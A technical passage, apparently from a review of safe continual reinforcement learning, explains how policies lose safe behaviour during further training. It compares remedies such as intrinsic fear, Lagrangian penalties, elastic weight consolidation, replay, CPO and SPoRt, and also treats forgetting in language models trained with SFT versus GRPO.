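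Lipton and colleagues built a game called *Adventure Seeker* to show the problem in its simplest form. A player stands at a position s, between 0 and 1, on a hill that slopes upwards to the right. Each move shifts the player by 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise, and earns a reward equal to s. If the player goes past either end, they fall and the episode ends. A good policy simply moves right below some threshold and left above it. A DQN quickly found such a policy, but with continued training it ended up always moving right. The DQN also kept failing at a constant rate on *Cart-Pole*, a standard task in which a cart has to keep a pole upright.

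Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts the probability F that a state will lead to catastrophe within a fixed number of moves, called the fear radius. When a catastrophe happens, the training program puts the states just before it into a danger buffer that it never empties. Earlier states of the episode go into a safe buffer. The fear network trains on equal numbers from both, so dangers make up half of its data however rare they have become. The DQN's target for an action then changes from the usual sum of reward r and best later value to

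r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′)

where s′ is the next state and λ sets the strength of the fear.

With a fear radius of 5 and λ = 40, every agent on *Adventure Seeker* stopped falling within 14 runs. *Cart-Pole* needed a radius of 20. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of moves while others kept failing, because the warning came too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of having the DQN sample catastrophic states more often, but this did no better than the ordinary DQN. Warning the agent when it nears a catastrophe therefore seems to matter, as well as replaying past catastrophes.

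In the three Atari games, every lost life counted as a catastrophe. Fear raised the score in all three and reduced the number of lives lost in *Asteroids*. In *Seaquest*, the agent scored much more but lost lives about as often as it did without fear.

They also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters the danger zone with a probability of at most ε, then training with a perfect fear network lowers the best achievable average return by at most λε. With λ = 40 and ε = 0.001, the reduction is at most 0.04. The theorem does not limit the number of catastrophes, and the method needs some catastrophes before it can learn anything, so it is better suited to a simulator than to a car.

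### The state coverage gap

A policy can also lose behaviour it will need later in the same task. Wołczyk and colleagues divide the states of a new task into CLOSE, which the agent meets from the start, and FAR, which it can reach only after learning to get through CLOSE. A state coverage gap occurs when the existing policy handles FAR well but CLOSE badly. Training then concentrates on CLOSE, and interference makes the policy worse on FAR before the agent gets there.

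Researchers trained a policy to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from Room 7 onward, then continued training it from Room 1. Its success rate in Room 7 fell considerably while it learned the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached Room 7 again, but never returned to its old level.

They found the same with a simulated robot arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, unplug a peg and push an object around a wall, in that order. The starting policy could do the last two jobs every time. After 100,000 steps of further training, its success rate at pushing the object around the wall had fallen to zero, although it still gave a high probability to the correct action in some parts of the task. A few wrong moves are enough to spoil an episode, so a skill can fail long before the network has lost all of it. In the end, starting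 from the existing policy worked no better than starting from scratch.

The loss can be permanent. Wołczyk and colleagues give a two-state example in which a single parameter θ sets the whole policy. The probability of moving from the start to the goal state is θ, and the probability of staying in the goal state is 2|θ − 0.5|. Entering or staying in the goal state earns 1, leaving it costs 1, and waiting at the start earns 0. At θ = 0 the policy would never leave the goal state, but it never reaches it. Raising θ lets the policy reach the goal state but at first also makes it more likely to leave. Training stops at θ = 0.11, where the expected return is 2.2, although θ = 1 would give 10.

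One comparison in these experiments supports missing data as the cause. Wołczyk and colleagues penalised the KL divergence between the old and new policies on stored states from the original training, and the arm completed all four jobs in 80 per cent of attempts. When they applied the penalty on the states the new policy was visiting, the arm failed completely. In that case, the penalty held the policy to its old, poor behaviour on CLOSE and did not protect FAR.

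These experiments all measured skill, and none included a safety limit. The mechanism should still apply to safety-critical states, many of which are rare or come late in a task, but relearning can do more harm there. The Montezuma agent only lost some lives in the game when it went back and relearned part of Room 7, whereas a robot that has forgotten how to behave near a cliff would have to relearn through real falls.

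### When the replay model forgets too

Some newer agents train on both stored moves and synthetic ones, which come from a generative model that they train on their experience. This technique is called generative replay. *Hazard Compression*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), shows that Lipton's loop can also run through this model. The agents in the study were penalised for violations, and the penalty grew while they exceeded their limit. The penalty worked, so hazardous moves disappeared from the buffer. The generative model was periodically retrained on that buffer, and it stopped producing hazardous moves too. Its hazard fidelity, a diagnostic score for how well it represents them, fell from 13.3 to 0.6 per cent.

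The remedy is a separate memory that stores rare hazardous moves and includes them whenever the model retrains. This brought hazard fidelity back to 8.6 per cent, recovering almost two-thirds of the loss. On a running task with a speed limit, violations fell by 99.8 per cent. Partial recovery was evidently enough there, but this result comes from only one task.

A second task failed because the strength of the penalty grew out of control. Hazard fidelity stayed high, so forgetting was not the cause. Introducing the penalty gradually and limiting gradient size reduced the cost by 76 per cent and kept 99.6 per cent of the reward that an unrestricted agent earned. Without the fidelity score, the two failures would have looked the same, because in both the agent broke its limit despite a penalty.

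*RIFAR* (2026) warns that when robots learn one job after another, generated replay may neglect the earlier behaviours most at risk of being forgotten. It proposes directing replay towards the behaviours that new training has changed most.

### Accidental and rewarded drift

In most of these cases, the unsafe behaviour does not increase the policy's return on the new task. In others, the policy gets a higher return by crossing the limit. The drift is accidental if the highest return a policy can achieve on the new task while keeping the limit equals the highest return any policy can achieve. If the return within the limit is lower, the drift is rewarded.

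The cliff robot's drift is accidental. Weights of (3, −6) would make it move at full speed 95 per cent of the time on open ground and only 5 per cent beside the cliff, so it could be both fast and safe. The drift between the two frozen lakes in Anisimov and colleagues' experiment is also accidental, because their network receives the lake's identity as an input and falling on one lake earns no reward on the other.

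Now suppose the shortest delivery route runs along the cliff, and the reward for the time saved by driving fast there outweighs the penalty for occasionally losing a robot. The training data include the cliff, and full speed has a positive advantage there even with the falls counted, so each update raises the cliff weight as well as the general one. Remembering every past fall would not help, because the policy is responding correctly to a reward that favours speed over safety. The same problem arises when a robot gets more reward by exceeding its speed limit.

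*Adventure Seeker* is imperfect evidence for accidental forgetting because its reward also encourages the agent to approach danger. Falling ends the episode and all future reward, so the best policy stays on the hill. But the reward rises all the way to the edge, and Lipton and colleagues attribute the collapse to this slope. Once the falls have left the buffer, moving further right looks better in all the experience the agent still has. They give the example of a robot barber that receives more praise for a closer shave, where the praise doesn't indicate where the skin begins. *Cart-Pole* is better evidence for purely accidental loss, because every step with the pole upright earns the same reward.

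*Seaquest* may be a case of rewarded drift. The agent kept losing lives despite its fear network, and Lipton and colleagues suggest it had found a way to trade lives for points. Wołczyk and colleagues found that an agent playing the adventure game *NetHack* lost a skill in a similar way. Its starting policy could partly solve a box-pushing puzzle that brings no immediate points, but further training replaced this skill with behaviour that earned points sooner. Solving the puzzle unlocks valuable equipment, so losing the skill hurt the agent later in the game.

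A developer can test whether the drift was accidental by training again on the new task with every unsafe action blocked. If the new policy earns as much as the drifted one, unsafe actions were not needed to reach that return, and the drift was accidental. A lower return is harder to interpret, because the reward may have favoured unsafe actions or the second training run may have gone worse.

The choice of remedy depends on whether the drift is accidental or rewarded. Training on old data, using a danger buffer or sharing fewer parameters can prevent accidental drift with little loss of reward. To prevent rewarded drift, a penalty has to outweigh the gain from crossing the limit. If crossing brings 5 extra points per episode and the penalty takes away 3, further training will make crossing more likely. Accidental drift can also turn into rewarded drift. Churn makes a policy try actions it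 had stopped taking, and if one of them crosses the limit and increases reward, later updates will reinforce it.

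## Penalties that discourage unsafe change

To keep training a policy without losing its safe behaviour, a developer can change what the training rewards or what data it uses. Three common methods are to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the policy breaks a limit, to penalise changes to parameters that mattered on earlier tasks, and to mix old experience into the new training data. All three are soft penalties, so a large enough reward on the new task can outweigh them.

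### Subtracting cost from reward

The simplest penalty method trains the policy on r(s,a) − β · c(s,a), where r is the task reward, c is the cost of an action and β is a fixed weight. Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The risky one returns 10 points and causes an accident on 20 per cent of trips, while the safe one returns 8 points and causes none. If c is 1 for an accident and 0 otherwise, the risky route is worth 10 − 0.2β on average. With β = 15, that is 10 − 3 = 7, so training favours the safe route. If a new task doubles the rewards but leaves the penalty unchanged, the risky route is worth 20 − 3 = 17 and the safe one 16, so training favours the risky route.

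A fixed weight also doesn't correspond to any particular limit. A bound of 5 per cent on accidents would let the original robot take the risky route on one trip in four. Yet training favours the risky route on every trip if β is below 10 and on none if β is above 10. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that in some smooth problems, too, no fixed weight gives the solution that the limit requires. They also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent. Of 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude, the 14 smallest left the average at about 50 per cent and the other six pushed it to 75 per cent or more. A finer search might have found a weight that worked, but each attempt takes a full training run. They add that a developer who lowers the weight relaxes the requirement, though the change looks like routine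 tuning.

### Letting the weight adjust itself

Lagrangian methods keep the limit d in the training program and adjust the weight to meet it. After each batch, the program estimates the expected cost J and sets

λ ← max(0, λ + K · (J − d))

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, replaces β, and K is a step size. The weight rises while the policy exceeds its limit and falls while the policy stays below it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a "learned price of constraint violation".

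In principle, no finite reward can outweigh this penalty forever, because λ can keep growing. But λ grows only while the policy breaks the limit. When the delivery robot's rewards double, λ has to rise from 10 to 20. The risky route has a cost of 0.2 against a limit of 0.05, so with K = 1, λ rises by 0.15 per update. The robot therefore has accidents on a fifth of its trips for 67 updates.

A long safe period makes this worse. Suppose the robot spends some time on a task where the risky route offers no advantage. The robot's cost is zero, so λ falls by 0.05 per update and reaches zero after 200 updates. When the risky route becomes attractive again, the robot starts with no penalty for taking it.

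In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trace the delay to λ only adding up past violations. In most of the simulated robot tasks they tried, the cost overshot its limit and settled slowly, or swung above and below it. They borrowed PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control from engineering, adding one term that responds to the current violation and another that responds when the cost is rising. This damped most of the swings.

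They also tested the effect of changing the scale of the rewards. With rewards ten times larger, λ must become ten times larger too, and in one test it had still not reached its final value when the run ended. Rescaling the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient made the learning curves nearly identical across a hundredfold range of rewards. This helps when the units change, but it gives the program no advance warning that a new task will make violations more attractive.

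More recent work still tries to address the delay. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a quadratic penalty that responds to violations immediately, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) instead forecasts changes in the environment and tightens the limits in advance. This led to fewer violations than fixed limits in a simulated motorway merge, but the method depends on accurate forecasts.

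### Elastic weight consolidation

A cost penalty acts on what the policy does now. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) tries to preserve what it learned before. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced it as an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σ_i (μ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ* holds the parameters at the end of the old task, and μ sets the overall strength. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the term to springs that pull each parameter back towards its old value. The stiffness of each spring depends on F_i, the parameter's Fisher information:

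F_i = average of ( ∂ log π_θ(a | s) / ∂θ_i )²

The average is taken over states and actions from the old task. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) explains that F_i measures how much the network's output would change if the parameter changed slightly.

For the cliff robot, whose policy is sigmoid(w · x), the squared term averages p(1 − p) · x² in each state. After the source task, p is 0.5 on open ground and 0.12 beside the cliff. If the robot spent half its time in each place, F is about 0.18 for the general weight and 0.05 for the cliff weight.

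Now let the robot train on open ground with μ = 1. The general weight rises until the pull of the reward equals the pull of the spring:

| Reward for full speed | Final general weight | Full speed on open ground | Full speed beside the cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 74% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.87 | 95% | 70% |

EWC keeps the robot mostly slow beside the cliff with the smaller reward. A developer would have to raise μ to 10 to get the same result with the larger reward.

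Lowering the cliff weight as the general weight rises would keep the robot both fast and safe. But standard EWC treats each parameter separately, so it penalises lowering the cliff weight too. A penalty using the full Fisher matrix, which also records how parameters interact, would pull the cliff weight down as the general weight rose, but that matrix is too big to compute for a large network.

Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, identify another weakness, which is that F approaches zero where the network is most confident. If the robot had learned to use full speed beside the cliff only 1 per cent of the time, p(1 − p) there would be 0.01 instead of 0.105, so the penalty would protect this behaviour less even though the robot had learned it better. Such a policy would also have to change more before it became dangerous, so the net effect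 on safety is unclear. Liu and Chang studied classifiers and found that reversing the sign of the network's scores while computing F reduced forgetting.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found signs of a similar problem. They changed a trained Atari agent's parameters only in ways that, according to F, should not have affected its output. The agent's score fell anyway, so F had underestimated the importance of some parameters. EWC still helped on sequences of ten Atari games, where a total score of 10 means human level at every game. Ordinary training never got above 1, while agents with EWC learned several games, though they did not match ten separately trained networks.

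F also depends on which states the developer samples. If the robot has learned to stay away from the cliff, a sample of its recent driving contains no cliff states, and F for the cliff weight is zero. The strength μ is also hard to carry over from one study to another. Van de Ven compared five ways researchers compute F and found that the best μ differed between them by orders of magnitude.

### Replaying old experience

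Replay suits the cliff robot well because the stored moves include drives beside the cliff where full speed had a negative advantage. Training on these moves lowers the cliff weight, while training on the new data raises the general weight.

Replay works less well when the old and new data conflict about the same state. Suppose full speed beside the cliff has an advantage of −1 in the old data and +3 in the new data, and the network cannot distinguish the two tasks. If the batch is half old data and half new, the average advantage is +1, so training makes full speed more likely. Old data would have to make up more than three-quarters of the batch to reverse this, and a larger reward in the new task would raise that share.

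Storing old data is another difficulty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that the memory needed grows in proportion to the number of tasks, and Liu and Chang add that keeping this data can raise privacy problems. A generative model that recreates the data needs less storage, but it can stop producing the hazardous moves that matter most.

### Eight methods on three robots

Coursey and colleagues tested all of these protections on simulated robots whose tasks keep changing. In two of their three benchmarks, a running robot loses legs and gets them back. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, goes through eight stages of a million steps each: intact, no back leg, intact, no front leg, no back leg, intact, no front leg, intact. The four-legged Ant follows the same sequence but loses both back legs or both front legs. The robots earn reward for speed and incur a cost of 1 for every step above a speed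 limit. The third benchmark, Safe Continual World, is the faucet, button and drawer sequence with the coffee mug. Each task lasts two million steps, and the cost is the mug's tilt in degrees.

The eight algorithms differ in what they protect:

- PPO has no protection.
- CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID aim to keep the expected cost per episode below 25. CPO has a theoretical bound on the cost after each update, PPO-Lag uses a Lagrange multiplier, and CPPO-PID uses the version by Stooke and colleagues.
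- PPO+EWC and experience replay aim to prevent forgetting. Replay takes half of each batch from a buffer of five million past moves.
- Safe EWC, which first appeared in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), combines EWC with a fixed cost penalty of β = 5.
- Cost-Fisher EWC leaves the reward alone and changes how EWC computes F.

Every algorithm ran with five random seeds. Final reward is the average over the last 20 episodes of each task. Total cost is the cost the robot incurs while training on a task, divided by the number of visits to it. Forgetting is the reward at the end of one visit minus the reward at the start of the next, and normalized forgetting divides this by the range of rewards during learning. For HalfCheetah, the averages over the three versions of the robot were:

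| Algorithm | Final reward | Normalized forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 ± 2,759 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 ± 110 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.284 | 831 ± 453 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 ± 281 |
| PPO+EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 ± 3,476 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 ± 1,182 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 ± 452 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 ± 3,417 |

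EWC alone did little for safety. PPO+EWC forgot as much as PPO, and its cost was 13 per cent lower, well within the spread between seeds. This is unsurprising, because PPO had learned to run above the speed limit and EWC preserves whatever the policy has learned. Adding the cost penalty reduced the total cost from 6,423 to 393. Coursey and colleagues did not test the penalty without EWC, so how much EWC contributed to that result is unknown.

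The penalty worked on HalfCheetah partly because it was large relative to the robot's reward, which at each step is roughly its speed in metres per second. With β = 5, the robot therefore gains from breaking the speed limit of 3.2 only if it runs faster than about 8.2 metres per second. Plain PPO received a reward of about 3,900 per 1,000-step episode on the intact robot, which suggests a speed of only about 3.9. If the rewards were ten times larger and the penalty stayed the same, the robot would gain from any speed above 3.7, which it could already reach.

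On HalfCheetah, the difference between Safe EWC's cost of 393 and CPO's 496 is too small to mean much with five seeds and this much spread. On the robot without a front leg, CPO was far safer, with a cost of 39 against 359 for Safe EWC. The results for Ant are clearer. Safe EWC's cost was 312 ± 66, against 886 ± 86 for CPO and 801 ± 83 for CPPO-PID, with almost the same reward. However, CPO and CPPO-PID were allowed a cost of 25 per episode, while Safe EWC was penalised for every violation, so its lower cost may come from the stricter target rather than from retaining safe behaviour better.

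Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the cost directly to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. They report that violations rose, and suggest that the cost term was too weak. But every figure they give for this version is identical to the one for PPO+EWC. The penalty probably had no effect, because a recorded cost is a constant, and adding a constant to the loss does not change the gradient.

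### The mug and the drawer

In Safe Continual World, CPO's cost spiked both times the button task began, although the rule about the mug never changed. Safe EWC had no such spikes, and its average total cost was 25,014, compared with 68,818 for CPO.

Safe EWC's safety gains came with a large loss in task performance. It completed 14 per cent of its tasks, while CPO completed 85 per cent. Safe EWC's success rate was 3 per cent on the faucet task, 39 per cent on the button task and zero on the drawer task. Because the mug stands between the arm and its target, an arm that seldom reaches the target has fewer chances to tip the mug. CPPO-PID showed the same pattern more strongly, with the lowest cost of all (18,057) and a success rate of 1 per cent.

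Safe EWC showed no spike, but its total cost on the button task itself was 42,172, against 8,388 for CPO, which completed the task every time. Both totals vary enormously between seeds, so they don't show that CPO was safer, but they do make the spikes weaker evidence for Safe EWC.

### Why Cost-Fisher EWC failed

Cost-Fisher EWC divides each sample's contribution to F by c + 1, where c is the cost of that step. It therefore penalises changes less for parameters that mattered mainly during violations, which was meant to let the policy forget unsafe behaviour and keep safe behaviour. On Ant, however, Cost-Fisher EWC had the highest total cost of all the methods, at 11,209, and on the other two benchmarks it was about as unsafe as PPO+EWC.

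The method failed partly because the change was small for the running robots. Their cost is either 0 or 1, so a violation only halves a sample's contribution. But the method also failed for a mug lying flat, where the cost is 90 and the contribution falls to 1/91. The more basic problem is that a weak penalty lets a parameter move but does not push it in a safe direction. The reward contains no cost term, so the freed parameters change in whatever way increases reward, which for the running robots means going faster.

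### What the study leaves unmeasured

The forgetting measure ignores cost, and it is also not very informative about a policy that never learned the task. In Safe Continual World, where the measure uses the success rate instead of the reward, CPPO-PID had the best score, −0.618, although it almost never completed a task.

Total cost measures safety, but it mixes early mistakes with drift. Five seeds are also few when runs differ this much. PPO's total cost in Safe Continual World, for example, was 112,210 ± 245,724. The study gives good evidence that preserving skill does not by itself preserve a safety limit, but much weaker evidence about which method best prevents safety drift.

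*Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025) includes the comparison that Coursey and colleagues left out. The researchers trained a policy in simulation to move a robot arm to any of four targets, then continued training it on a real arm, one target at a time. Some versions trained only for reward and others for reward and safety, each with and without EWC. The researchers also tested saved copies of the policies on the targets that were not being trained at the time.

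Both versions trained only for reward learned to move faster, overshot the target and hit the arm's joint safety limits, even with EWC. Both versions with a safety objective kept the arm within those limits. Without EWC, the safe policy became specialised to the current target, while with EWC it did almost as well on the other three. However, EWC also made the arm slower to become safe where the original policy had been poor. The experiment used five seeds and only ten updates per target, so it is weak evidence about long sequences of training.

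One safety objective is stricter than a weighted penalty. When the measured cost exceeds the limit by more than a set margin, the training program ignores the reward and follows only the gradient that reduces cost, so even a large reward cannot outweigh the limit in that update. But the rule takes effect only after an earlier update has made the policy unsafe.

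## Limits on how far an update may go

Trust-region methods try to stop an update from making the policy unsafe by letting it move the policy only a short distance. The trust region is the set of policies within that distance of the current one. If the current policy has a low cost and the new policy behaves almost the same way, the new cost should also be low. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) turned this idea into a theorem in *Constrained Policy Optimization* and built CPO on it.

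### Why a nearby policy has a similar cost

The derivation starts from an exact formula. Let J be a policy's expected discounted cost. Let the cost advantage A(s,a) be the extra cost that follows from action a in state s, compared with what the old policy incurs from s on average. Then

J(new) − J(old) = 1/(1 − γ) · average of A(s,a)

where the average covers the states the new policy visits and the actions it takes there. Nobody has run the new policy yet, so the training program has no record of those states. CPO averages over the states the old policy visited instead. For a very small change the two averages agree, but a larger change can take the policy into states that the data do not cover.

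The size of this error depends on how often the two policies act differently. The total variation (TV) between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Once the policies have acted differently, they can stay apart for the rest of the episode, which lasts about 1/(1 − γ) steps after discounting. As a result, the two distributions of visited states differ by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average TV. Let ε be the largest absolute value, in any state, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. (This ε has nothing to do with PPO's clipping range.) Multiplying these factors gives a maximum error of

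2γε/(1 − γ)² · average TV

CPO limits the average KL divergence to δ, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality converts this into a limit on TV: the average TV is at most √(δ/2). CPO also accepts only a policy whose cost, as calculated on the old policy's states, is at most d. The true cost therefore satisfies

J(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

### An excess of 140 on a maximum of 100

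With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, √(2δ) is about 0.141, the numerator is about 0.014, and dividing by 0.01² gives a permitted excess of about 140. But if each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound rules out no policy.

With γ = 0.9, the same formula permits an excess of about 1.3 out of a maximum of 10, so the bound can be informative for short tasks. At γ = 0.99, δ would have to be about 20,000 times smaller to reduce the excess to 1. This example also uses a small ε, which could in principle be close to 100. Nobody can measure ε before the update, because it depends on the new policy and on every state, including those no policy has visited.

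Achiam and colleagues first derived an update that counts the error term as part of the cost, which would keep the true cost within d. They found that its steps might be too small when γ is close to 1, so they replaced it with the fixed trust region. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends their analysis to another kind of constraint and arrives at the same dependence on γ.

CPO can work even when the bound is empty. In Achiam and colleagues' simulations, it mostly kept robots near their cost limit. The evidence for its safety comes from such experiments rather than from the theorem.

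### From the theorem to a training program

The theorem assumes exact averages, but a program has to estimate them from a batch of runs. Suppose the limit allows falls on 5 per cent of crossings and the policy really falls on 8 per cent. In about 18 per cent of batches of 100 crossings, the policy will fall five times or fewer and appear to comply.

CPO also approximates the cost as a linear function of the parameters and the KL divergence as a quadratic one, then shortens the step until the estimated limits hold. If the policy still exceeds the cost limit, CPO can take a recovery step that reduces the cost and ignores the reward. As a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues added a learned prediction of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon to the cost. In their tests, this almost made up for the approximation errors.

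*Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) changes how the algorithm measures distance between policies, so that the trust region contains only policies within the cost limit. In theory, this keeps every policy safe throughout training. But the algorithm has to estimate where the limit lies, and noisy cost estimates can put it in the wrong place.

PPO's clipping restrains updates less tightly than a trust region does. In the cliff robot example, training on moves made on open ground can push the probability of full speed beside the cliff past the permitted range. Including a full-speed move beside the cliff in the batch may not prevent this. If that move ended badly, its gradient stays active and opposes the rise, but if it ended well, its gradient falls to zero once the probability leaves the range, so it does not pull the probability back.

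A true limit on average KL divergence also allows rare, dangerous actions to become much more likely. With δ = 0.01, an update can raise an action's probability from 0.1 to about 0.8 per cent in every state. If the update instead changes the policy only in a state that accounts for 1 per cent of visits, the same action's probability there could rise from 0.1 to 22 per cent.

As with PPO's clipping, small steps can add up to a large change. Ten updates, each with a KL divergence of 0.01, can raise an action's probability from 1 to 50 per cent. The divergence from the original policy is then about 1.6, not 0.1, because steps in the same direction compound. CPO has some protection against this on the task in training, because it measures the cost again before each update and compares it with the same limit d. It does not measure the cost on earlier tasks, so violations there can grow with every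 update.

### Measuring from a fixed safe policy

One way to stop drift from accumulating is to measure every update from the same reference policy. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) does this by capping each action's probability, in every state, at α times its probability under a tested safe policy.

The guarantee holds because a path's probability contains one policy term per step, so over T steps the new policy can make any path at most α^T times as likely. This applies to every unsafe path, and adding them up gives

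violation probability (new) ≤ α^T · violation probability (reference)

With α = 1.1 and 50 steps, α^T is about 117, so a violation probability of 0.1 per cent can grow to about 12 per cent. For episodes of 73 steps or more, the bound allows 100 per cent. To keep the probability below 1 per cent over 50 steps, α could be at most 1.047. To apply this theorem, developers need only run the reference policy many times and calculate an upper limit on its violation rate, whereas CPO's theorem contains an unknown quantity, ε.

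SPoRt enforces the ratio limit regardless of how well training goes. It trains an unrestricted network on the new task, and at every step a separate calculation replaces the network's output with the closest distribution that respects the limit, so only the corrected policy acts. This mechanism is structural, unlike the soft penalties in the previous section, because a larger reward can change the network but not the correction.

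Cloete and colleagues tested SPoRt on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without entering a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the reference policy gave an upper limit of 0.9 per cent on its violation probability. To keep T small, they had the robot choose actions a tenth as often as usual and cut the maximum episode length from 100 steps to 21. They then rewarded the robot for reaching the goal quickly.

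At α = 1.12 the guaranteed limit was about 10 per cent, and the average successful run had become 2.1 per cent shorter. The guaranteed limit reached 100 per cent at about α = 1.25, but measured safety was far better. When the network was trained with the correction, the upper limit estimated from 1,000 test runs stayed near 2.5 per cent even at α = 100, and runs were 14 per cent shorter. When it was trained without the correction, its average path at α = 100 went through the hazard. Most of the useful improvement therefore came at values of α for which the theorem offers no protection.

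The method's guarantee holds only if the policy samples its actions, because always choosing the most probable action would usually raise that action's probability by more than a factor of α. For the bell-shaped action distributions in the experiment, the corrected policy must also vary its actions less than the reference policy does, so a reference policy that hardly explores leaves little room for improvement.

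### Which states count

SPoRt applies its correction in every state the policy encounters, so if developers tested the reference policy on the source task, the bound for that task still holds after training on a new one. Most KL limits don't cover the source task, because the training program computes the divergence on data from the new task.

KL divergence measured only on open ground can miss a large change in the cliff robot's behaviour. Many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each update. If the cliff weight shrinks from −2 to 0, the robot behaves the same on open ground, where the cliff number is 0, so the KL divergence measured there is zero. But beside the cliff, the robot now drives at full speed as often as it does on open ground. The choice of states also determined whether a KL penalty protected the old skills of Wołczyk and colleagues' robot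 arm.

Even so, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that KL divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Others used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method related to PPO that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. At equal success on the new task, the models trained with GRPO kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while those trained with SFT lost much more.

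The GRPO runs had no KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute their result to on-policy data, meaning answers the model itself just produced. Training on these shifts probability among answers the model already gives, whereas SFT can pull the model towards answers it would almost never give. They prove that, in a simplified setting where answers are either right or wrong, policy-gradient training ends at the policy that always answers correctly and is closest in KL divergence to the starting policy.

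They examined the link with KL in a small network that had learned to recognise digits and items of clothing. They trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones, then measured what it forgot about clothing. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while parameter change weighted by Fisher information, which is what EWC penalises, explained 58 per cent. They then calculated which correct labels required the smallest KL divergence and used them for SFT. The network trained on these labels forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that KL divergence affects forgetting in this setting. In the language models, KL explained 71 per cent of the variation.

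Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, agree about on-policy data but find a weaker link with KL. They trained Llama and Qwen language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles. They then tested each model on the other two tasks, further mathematics problems and two safety datasets. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, SFT lowered average accuracy on these tests by 28 to 39 percentage points. GRPO lowered it by 3.4 points after instruction training and did not lower it after training on general knowledge or arithmetic.

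Removing GRPO's KL penalty had little effect on forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Across the runs, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. One small Qwen model had a KL divergence of 3.0 after SFT on general knowledge and lost 14.0 points. After GRPO on arithmetic, the same model had a divergence of 34.9 but lost only 0.9 points.

These results are encouraging for safety, but they do not measure it separately. The published drops are averages over five tests, so a 3.4-point drop could come from a 17-point fall on one safety dataset. Chen and colleagues also simulated learning with simple bell curves and found that reinforcement learning began to forget as the new task moved further from what the model already did.

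Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, tested harder changes of task. They took models that process both images and text and trained them in sequence on five datasets, covering medical questions, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. They used recent datasets because they suspected that those in earlier studies were already familiar to the models. The table gives average accuracy over the five tasks, measured just after the model learned each one and again at the end of the sequence.

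| Model size and method | Just after learning | At the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| 4 billion, GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| 4 billion, GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| 2 billion, GRPO | 55.9% | 44.3% | 11.6 |
| 2 billion, GRPO with KL penalty | 48.8% | 42.3% | 6.5 |

Models trained with reinforcement learning forgot about half as much as those trained with SFT. Luo and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty on current-task data fails to prevent forgetting and makes the model learn less, but their results are mixed. With the penalty, the smaller model ended up worse, and it may have forgotten less only because it had learned less. The larger model learned nearly as much with the penalty as without it and ended 3.7 points higher.

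They argue that the divergence should be measured on earlier tasks, and prove that the fall in average reward on an earlier task is at most

B · √(H · KL / 2)

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) in an answer, and KL is the average divergence per token on that task's prompts, along answers from the old policy. If the reward is 1 for an answer that meets a safety limit and 0 otherwise, this directly bounds safety drift. But long answers weaken it, just as long episodes weaken CPO's bound. With 1,000 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 per token permits a fall of 22 percentage points, and 0.002 permits any fall at all.

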